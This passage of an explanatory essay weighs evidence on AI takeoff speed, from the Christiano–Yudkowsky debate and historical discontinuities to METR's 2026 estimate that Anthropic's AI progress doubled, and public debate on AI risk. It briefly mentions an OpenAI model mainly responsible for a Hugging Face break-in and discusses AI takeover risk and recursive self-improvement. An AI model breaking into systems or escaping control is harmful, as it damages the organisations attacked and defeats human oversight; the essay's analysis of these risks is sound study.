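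Christiano thought AI could improve many parts of the economy without running into such rules, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips. He also thought it unlikely that every country would refuse. By the end of the night, he had mainly changed his mind about what Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky did not necessarily expect an AI to suddenly start making enormous profits, even though he thought one could suddenly destroy the world.

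If regulation keeps AI's economic effects small, Yudkowsky's forecast will look better, but that wouldn't show whether the underlying technology was advancing in jumps. Christiano agreed that barriers could cause a hard takeoff. He thought one was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

### Jumps in the history of technology

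Both men kept choosing historical examples that supported their views. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to count historical cases more systematically. It measured a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend a development arrived. Suppose a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been improving by two points a year. If it now scores 800, it has gained 200 points in five years. That would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the technology is 95 years ahead of the trend.

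The researchers counted a result more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend as a discontinuity, and one more than a hundred years ahead as a large discontinuity. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result obviously departed from it. Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 had at least one discontinuity, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events, including the seven below, accounted for all of these large, robust discontinuities.

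| Event | What suddenly increased | Approximate years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Energy released per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | 400 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 350 |
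| The Paris Gun of 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| A new superconductor in 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Some of these jumps mattered less than one would expect from their size. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years and never filled its holds, and a boiler explosion on its maiden voyage killed six people. The first telegraph cable was so slow that a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction.

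This pattern mostly supports Christiano. The study looked at 16 features, such as a ship's size, that are desirable but not the product's main purpose. These features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. People may leave more easy gains unclaimed when they are not trying very hard to get them.

Transatlantic flight fits Yudkowsky's view better. According to Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the Wright brothers' first airplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest ocean liners. But airplanes could not fly far enough until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners. Sixteen years of fairly gradual improvement in airplanes therefore produced a sudden jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic.

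Anyone tracking the range of airplanes could have predicted this, and Grace thinks the same was true of missiles. AI might similarly improve for years at separate parts of research and then suddenly become useful when it can finish a whole project. People would have some warning if they measured the right thing, though the right measure is easier to identify afterwards.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change of this kind, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace says this needs checking, but it suggests that AI progress might not return to its earlier rate after a jump.

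The study's figure of 32% is probably higher than the share among all technologies, because the researchers chose trends that they thought were likely to contain discontinuities. It also isn't an estimate of the chance that AI will jump. A separate post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Under the post's further assumption that only a third of those would pass a stricter test, the figure would be 8%.

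On average, each trend in AI Impacts' study had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity. That is about 1% over a decade, which is the more relevant figure for whether AI will jump in the next ten years. But such discontinuities accounted for 14% of all the progress, and this figure is more relevant to whether AI will cross a particular stretch, such as the one between human level and superintelligence, in a single jump. Neither figure accounts for anything specific to AI, such as its ability to help with its own development.

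AI Impacts examined two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either. It did not include Go, where Christiano's own estimate would put AlphaZero right at the ten-year threshold.

### Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything they could bet on, but eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best high school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

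In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano had written that if he lost the bet, he might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a loss would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on steadily building larger models. He also warned that the bet was a poor test of their main disagreement, because few people had invested in AI for proving theorems and so there was hardly any trend for a result to depart from.

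Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI's medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about its progress. The problems happened to include none of intermediate difficulty, where a success would have shown something new. The five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had done.

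Patel recounts that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem by autumn 2026. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI describes its earlier progress as a series of tests that take top human mathematicians about 0.1, 1, 10 and then 100 minutes per problem, the last being the International Mathematical Olympiad. Suppose the Millennium Prize problem would take one mathematician ten years, or 20,000 hours, which is 12,000 times as long as an Olympiad problem. Tadepalli uses a trend in which the length of task AI can manage doubles every 131 days. At that rate, AI should have needed almost five years to go from Olympiad problems to the Millennium Prize problem, but it took a little over one.

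This comparison is rough, because Tadepalli's trend describes tasks that AI completes half the time, whereas a famous proof may be one success among many failures. Even if the comparison is right, AI was less than four years ahead of schedule, and AI Impacts only counts a jump of at least ten years as a discontinuity. On a measure that doubles every 131 days, ten years of progress multiplies the starting value by roughly 250 million. A definition based on years works well for bridges and ships, but it could miss almost any jump that mattered in AI.

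An AI can suddenly start succeeding at a task even if its underlying ability improves gradually. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that makes mistakes in 10% of steps almost never finishes. At a 1% error rate, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.1%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Both improvements cut the error rate tenfold, but someone who only counted finished proofs would see a sudden breakthrough.

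Broad indices, by contrast, can make sudden gains look gradual. If an index averages 40 tests and AI goes from zero to full marks on one of them every month, the index rises smoothly by 2.5 points a month even though each ability arrived in a jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index could therefore rise steadily whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was right about individual skills.

AI's abilities are also very uneven. Ord notes that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions, which means it has passed the best people at one part of mathematics while remaining behind at another. This unevenness favors Christiano's gradual view as long as the missing skills slow down everything else, but it favors Yudkowsky's expectation of a jump if impressive tools are only one missing skill away from being a working researcher.

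Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether capabilities have jumped, because companies don't always release models as soon as they build them. The Olympiad models were experimental, and OpenAI kept the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in for internal use. An apparent jump may therefore only reflect a delayed release. Christiano expected in 2021 that the size of the steps people saw would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release something.

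### How the predictions have fared

Christiano's best prediction was probably about programming. In 2021 OpenAI had just introduced Codex, a model that writes code, and Christiano did not think it was useful yet. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would eventually make programming much faster. This is close to what happened, if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported is even roughly right. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two.

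Christiano also expected investment in AI to rise rapidly before AI became dangerous, and it has. He was too cautious about the amounts. He suggested that Codex might start by earning less than $10 million a year and double annually, which would have brought it to at most about $320 million by 2026. AI programming tools now earn far more.

He misjudged Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. He believed it was selling them at about ten times what they cost and that competitors would soon bring the price down. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. This was a small part of the conversation, but it counts against the third step of his argument, because anyone who caught up could have made a great deal of money, and for years nobody did.

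Yudkowsky forecast the Olympiad result better than Christiano did, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics since then looks more like what he described. As he expected, world economic growth has also stayed close to its usual rate while AI has become much more capable, but Christiano's forecast does not require growth to speed up until later. Yudkowsky thought programming was one of the likelier fields for AI to make sudden profits because it has few regulations.

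The people who expected the fastest progress somewhat overestimated it for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. This is evidence more about speed than about jumps, since *AI 2027* describes a fairly continuous rise.

Most of Yudkowsky's view remains untested. He expects the decisive jump when an AI first reaches the core of general intelligence or becomes able to sustain its own improvement, and he made few predictions about the years before that. Christiano complained that someone who will not make predictions in advance should not claim later that events proved him right. The complaint is fair, but a theory that is hard to test can still be true. Five years of steadily improving programming tools are decent evidence about the next programming tool, but weaker evidence about the first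 AI that can run a research project alone.

Christiano said he would look for a point at which AI makes the entire field of AI research move twice as fast, followed perhaps by a second doubling after six months and a third after another three. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the field's overall output, including realistic bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers kept it from ever doubling.

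## What measurements and forecasts showed in 2026

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This differs slightly from the first doubling Christiano said he would look for, which concerns the whole field's output rather than one company's models. But METR looked for the feedback loop in the company's own records, with access it called unprecedented.

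### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free. The team saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

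METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns progress on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and gradable results. METR compares the new pace with that of the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas news reports such as AP (2026) compared it with the pace a year earlier. The published figures come mostly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

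| Basis of the estimate | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, and that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. The team was not unanimous about the overall judgment.

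The baseline may also be unusually low, because Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025. For example, if a company normally gains 10 points a year but gained only 7 a year during the baseline period, a current gain of 13.3 a year is 1.9 times the baseline rate but only 1.33 times the normal rate.

Anthropic's released models give weaker evidence of a lasting change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, and an otherwise unchanged trend. Scores for newer internal models make a faster trend more plausible. METR dated each model from when most of the developer's employees could use it, so that a delayed release would not look like slow progress.

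METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

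METR reported that AI mostly helped people do research and did not yet replace them. AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

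METR has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and it notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague reviewed that person's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. None of this suggests that METR's number is wrong, and the unpublished evidence may well be stronger than the published evidence. But outsiders who rely on a figure of two, rather than 1.1 or 1.4, have to trust METR's judgment.

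Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and automated research is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

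### Why doubled progress might need ten times the labor

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calls the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, "much bigger" than the Hugging Face attack. Her main reason is that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

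She starts from effective compute, the measure that Davidson used in his 2023 forecast:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an improvement in algorithms that has the same effect as adding chips. Suppose effective compute used to grow by three units a year on a logarithmic scale, one from extra training compute and two from better algorithms. Doubling that rate means growing by six units a year. If training compute still supplies only one, algorithms have to supply five, so they must improve 2.5 times as fast as before. If chips and algorithms had originally contributed equally, the figure would be three times. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the speedup may be smaller than METR thinks and AI may not have caused all of it.

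Next, she considers what it takes to find better algorithms, and assumes that research labor and computing for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labor × computing for experiments)

If computing power for experiments has stayed on its old trend, doubling the rate at which algorithms improve takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times the labor.

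This would be enough to start the acceleration but not to maintain it. After several months at the faster pace, researchers have used up many of the easier ideas. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now has to multiply research labor by about ten, though she says a much higher or lower figure is plausible.

Cotra compares tenfold labor here to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate much of each other's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the same idea "serial labor acceleration". A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be equally happy with no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, thought at the time that a fourfold acceleration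 at Anthropic was very unlikely.

Anthropic's staff think they are well past that. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is close to Cotra's figure but poor evidence for it, because people voted with emoji and may have been thinking of tasks where AI helped most. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

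Estimates based on measured output are lower. Anthropic reported in 2026 that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR (2026) published a model that treats research as a combination of coding and other work, weighted by the time each takes. In that model, if coding took a third of researchers' time and nothing else sped up, eight times the code would make them 8^(1/3) = 2 times as productive. This assumes the extra code is as useful as the old code.

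Another test of the tenfold figure is what researchers would give up to keep their AI. In Cotra's equation, ten times the labor helps as much as ten times the computing for experiments, so Anthropic should prefer losing 90% of that computing to losing its AI. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this argument with a slightly different model. In that model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment computing, or fire 98% of its researchers, than go without frontier AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree.

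OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing, or 40% of its staff, to have current frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

The figure of 1.3 is probably too low to compare with Cotra's 12, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and her baseline is research with very little help from AI. It also comes from another company. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain entirely. A gain of 1.3 times would fit Naam's view that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak, but a tenfold gain would be hard to reconcile with it.

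### The laboratories' own figures

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

The trend is more striking than the level. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude has already taken on. If Anthropic handed over the easy parts first, as most managers would, the trend should flatten.

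A share of 26% also could not produce a tenfold speedup by itself. Suppose the work Claude does used to take up 26% of the time people spent on the research. If Claude did that work instantly and nothing else changed, the research would go 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. For the research to go ten times as fast, AI would also have to help people do the other 74% more than seven times as fast.

OpenAI's figures are more useful for seeing where AI still fails. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, the company estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users.

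A person who delegates a four-hour task and gets back a failure has to notice the failure, work out what went wrong and often do the task anyway. If checking each result takes half an hour and half of the attempts at a three-hour task fail, the expected human time is

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 hours

The researcher is then only 1.5 times as fast, although the agent does half of the tasks alone. At a 79% success rate, the average task takes 1.13 hours, which makes the researcher about 2.7 times as fast. At 25% it takes 2.75 hours, and using the agent is hardly worth the trouble. A rise in the success rate from 80% to 95% would speed up a researcher more than a rise from 25% to 40%, so if success rates keep climbing, some of the largest gains may still be ahead. The times in this example are invented, and researchers can save more time by running several agents at once.

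### Other explanations for the speedup

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but came to see this as a serious gap. The model Tadepalli uses predicts that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI, if Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its old trend implied.

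Tadepalli thinks it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to have bought more computing. Researchers who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of two days will soon have more experiments than their chips can run. In Cotra's equation, the product of labor and experiment computing has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9, so if the computing doubled, labor would have to rise by a factor of only 2 to 4.5.

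A later calculation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% once the extra computing is counted. AI might deserve some credit for that computing too, since on this account Anthropic bought the chips partly because AI had made its researchers more productive. But an intelligence explosion in software has to continue on a fixed supply of chips. If the doubled pace depended on buying more chips, chip manufacturing capacity could limit the next doubling.

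The pace of progress has also nearly doubled before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A new method can speed up progress for a while, and the resulting curve doesn't show whether people or machines discovered the method.

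In April 2026, Epoch AI checked four measures and found an acceleration in three of them. Reasoning models fit a separate straight line, two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Epoch found no acceleration in the fourth measure, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the doubling it found at Anthropic comes on top of most of this earlier acceleration. That makes the new result more impressive, but it could still have a similar cause.

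Google DeepMind's recovery is harder to reconcile with a strong feedback loop. Tadepalli and many others had thought the company was out of the race. They believed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to pull away. But in the autumn, DeepMind's Gemini 4 models did extremely well on benchmarks. If research help from internal AI already decided who was ahead, a company with weaker internal AI should have kept falling behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, and its enormous supply of chips may help explain the recovery.

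Revenue growth has slowed. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. But Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) that Anthropic's quarterly growth then fell from about 144% to about 47%. Fortune also reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been roughly flat for two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

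Anthropic's slowdown is mild by most standards, since growth of 47% a quarter still multiplies revenue by 4.7 in a year. Revenue is also an indirect measure of capability. A company short of chips has to choose between selling its AI and using it for research, and customers may need months to find a use for a better model. These are fair reasons not to read too much into the slowdown, but people who took the fast growth of early 2026 as a sign of acceleration should not dismiss the same measure now that growth has slowed.

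### How the forecasts moved

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February 2026, they found that events were moving more slowly than the scenario had predicted. For example, it predicted a score of 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. *AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI would speed up research, though revenue was slightly higher than it forecast.

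AI Futures Project measured progress at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. If that pace continued, the takeoff that *AI 2027* fits into 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adjusting for an expected slowdown in hiring and training compute moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland both personally expected a later start. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. By July, new data had raised the measured pace from 65% to about 75% of the predicted one.

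METR's assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts within five days. On November 10, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is roughly what METR's figures imply, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. The update put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

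Their forecasts use two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would fire all its human researchers to keep, even if they were the best in the world. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually everything. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the first would arrive before 2029. In November, the whole team expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

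They reached the first date in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the rise in Anthropic's automated work gives late 2027.
- Extending the speedups that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these four methods offers limited reassurance because they all rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. Some also start from METR's estimate, so an error in that estimate would move several dates at once. A model that gave the current situation less than a 4% chance three months earlier may also not be the best guide to the next twelve months, even after being adjusted to match. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

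Other forecasters drew different lessons from the same number. Mowshowitz was surprised only by how many people had not expected it, since employees of the leading companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Tadepalli thinks people changed their minds too quickly, and points out that METR measured the automation of AI research, not progress toward an AI that surpasses experts at everything. METR's measurement provides little evidence about whether an AI company will run short of data on medicine, management or construction.

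If an AI can do all AI research by autumn 2027 and surpasses experts at everything by December, the interval between the two milestones would be a few months, which would be a hard takeoff. There is now some evidence for the date of the first milestone, but the length of the interval still depends on a model of what automated research can achieve, which METR did not test.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development continues without slowing. He put the risk of an AI takeover over that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies go at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

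His forecast depends on both when AI automates research and how fast it improves afterward. In November 2026, AI could not yet do the most important parts of training a model on its own, so superintelligence by November 2027 would require AI to finish automating research and then improve enormously within twelve months. The other two-thirds of his probability includes futures in which full automation takes until 2030 and the takeoff that follows is just as hard. His probability of a hard takeoff could therefore be considerably higher than one in three.

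Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues that a company that saw its AI going wrong halfway through an intelligence explosion might not dare to stop if China could steal the same AI and carry on.

### What a doubled pace implies about takeoff

A doubled pace shows that AI companies can speed up, but the speed of a takeoff depends on how the pace changes after that. As an invented example, suppose superintelligence would take ten more years at the old pace, with AGI as the halfway point. Each row of the table starts with one period at twice the old pace.

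| What the pace does next | Time until superintelligence | Takeoff from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old pace after a year | 9 years | 5 years |
| Stays doubled | 5 years | 2½ years |
| Doubles again every year | 2½ years | 9 months |
| Doubles again every six months | 1 year 8 months | 5 months |

The first two rows are soft takeoffs and the last two are hard. METR's measurement is compatible with all of them. Lorica (2026) emphasizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

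In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the assessment strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI has to provide more research labor, the labor has to produce more effective research even with limited chips, and the research has to produce better AI.

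Davidson raised his estimate of the first link a lot, because a modest rise in capability seems to have produced a great deal of labor. He raised the other two only slightly. The doubled pace is evidence against the most extreme view of the chip shortage, that extra labor barely helps unless computing also grows faster. It is only weak evidence about the view he finds more plausible, that scarce chips cap the speedup at several times today's pace. He concludes that it "could still go either way". He expects full automation to make progress much faster than it is now, even without further acceleration.

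Repeating the same measurement a year later would be most informative. Cotra's reasoning implies that AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at twice the old pace, because ideas get harder to find. If AI did most of Anthropic's research by autumn 2027 and progress were still only twice as fast, the growing difficulty of finding ideas or the shortage of chips would be offsetting the gains, and a soft takeoff would look more likely. Progress at four times the old pace would favor a hard takeoff, particularly if computing power for experiments had grown no faster than before.

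That last condition requires a number that Anthropic has not published. The reporting rules that Chan and colleagues proposed in September would supply it.

The index will become less useful as models get full marks on more of its tests, which METR says is already happening. Counting public discoveries would be a better way to check whether faster research is producing anything outside the company. In an August study listed in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. The study is worth repeating because it came too early to include the many mathematical results that AI produced in the autumn. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case because a computer can check a proof. Faster progress in fields that require physical experiments, such as chemistry or robotics, would be stronger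 evidence that a software explosion could spread.

If the company with the best internal AI leaves its rivals further behind with each generation, the feedback loop is probably strong and takeoff may have a single leader, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008. If DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories keep catching up, most of the gains are probably spreading to rivals or coming from chips that anyone with enough money can buy.

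These measurements are useful only if they arrive in time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published a week later, which is quick for an outside investigation. If the pace doubled every six months, it would quadruple between yearly assessments, and in the scenario in the last row of the table, the entire takeoff could happen between two assessments.

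## Whether public debate skips the question, and why

Some researchers who consider takeoff speed the central question also think public debate skips it. Their case is stronger for 2023 to 2025 than for the autumn of 2026, and stronger for famous public events than for specialist blogs, where people have argued over takeoff since 2008. An Associated Press report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), brought METR's estimate to newspaper readers in southern India.

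### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ..." When it came out on May 30, 2023, Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories, including OpenAI's Sam Altman. Hinton and Bengio also signed.

The sentence doesn't indicate how quickly AI might become dangerous. Its two comparisons don't help, since a pandemic spreads over months while a nuclear missile can cross an ocean in half an hour.

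A 22-word statement has to leave out nearly everything, so the omission of speed doesn't mean the signatories thought it was unimportant. The Center for AI Safety wanted to "open up discussion" and to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, argued in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before covid, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Setting up institutions early is sensible at any takeoff speed, so people could accept his advice without asking which speed to expect.

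### The Munk Debate of June 2023

About three weeks later, four AI researchers debated before a sold-out hall in Toronto whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute.

Takeoff came up only in passing. In his opening statement, as summarized in Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark mentioned that a superhuman AI could recursively improve itself and share new skills with other AIs. He also rejected LeCun's idea that developers could make AI safe by refining it step by step, arguing that this works for weaker technologies but not for one powerful enough to wipe out humanity. This argument is about how much damage one mistake could do, and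 it would apply even if AI took fifty years to become that powerful.

LeCun came much closer to taking a position on takeoff. He thought the risk was negligible because superhuman AI would not suddenly appear and take over. He expected developers to first build a system about as smart as a mouse, make sure it behaved properly, and then build something a little smarter. He compared this to the decades of engineering that made turbojets reliable. The LessWrong post *Munk Debate on AI* interprets his position as a forecast that there will be no fast takeoff.

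LeCun's case for safety depends on that forecast, since nobody could make a jet engine reliable in a week. Bengio replied that LeCun was proposing solutions, which meant there was a problem to fix. This was a good answer to the motion, but it did not challenge LeCun's forecast.

In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt, who tries to explain AI risk to the public, compared the four debaters' views. His table covers ten topics, such as the probability of a catastrophe and whether a superintelligence would seek power, but not takeoff speed. One reader commented that the skeptics had made the best points, including that "foom" was incoherent. Someone pointed out in reply that "Nobody argued pro foom".

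The debaters spent more time on timelines. Bengio thought superhuman AI might be five to twenty years away, while Mitchell considered it too distant to worry about and so had little reason to discuss what would happen afterward. Even von Wendt, who was listening carefully, recorded Bengio's figure of 10% to 50% as the probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote to correct him, explaining that it was the probability of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

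One debater compared the situation to sailing toward a waterfall. Bengio was worried about the waterfall, Mitchell doubted that it existed, and another possibility was that people would find a solution once they got closer. Nobody pursued the question of how fast the current was, although whether the crew could safely wait depended on it.

### What votes and polls measure

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that AI posed an existential threat, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so people voted later by email, and 64% agreed while 36% disagreed. The skeptics technically won by gaining support, but nobody knows how many people replied, and a three-point shift could easily be chance.

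Even a larger and more reliable vote would not have shown what voters thought about takeoff. Tegmark said his side was only arguing that the risk was above zero, and a person could agree with that whether they expected takeoff to last a week or a century.

Polls on whether AI is developing too fast have a similar limitation. A teacher tired of marking chatbot-written essays could say yes, and so could an illustrator who has lost clients or a forecaster who expects superintelligence six months after AGI. Someone who expects a hard takeoff, but not until 2070, might say no. Politicians can learn from such polls whether voters would support slowing AI down, but the polls measure people's feelings about the current pace rather than their expectations about takeoff.

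A poll about takeoff would have to ask about the time between two events, such as when AI can do nearly any job as well as a person and when it is far better than the best people at nearly all of them. The answers could range from "a few weeks" to "more than fifty years", with options for "never" and "don't know". If most people chose "don't know", that would be decent evidence that the public debate had not reached them.

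News coverage would need a similar test, because a few famous events are a small sample. Somebody would have to count how many of several hundred articles about the dangers of AI mention how quickly it might go beyond human level. Searching for the word "takeoff" would miss many of them, since a journalist can describe a year of progress happening in a few weeks without using the term.

### The reception of Yudkowsky and Soares's book

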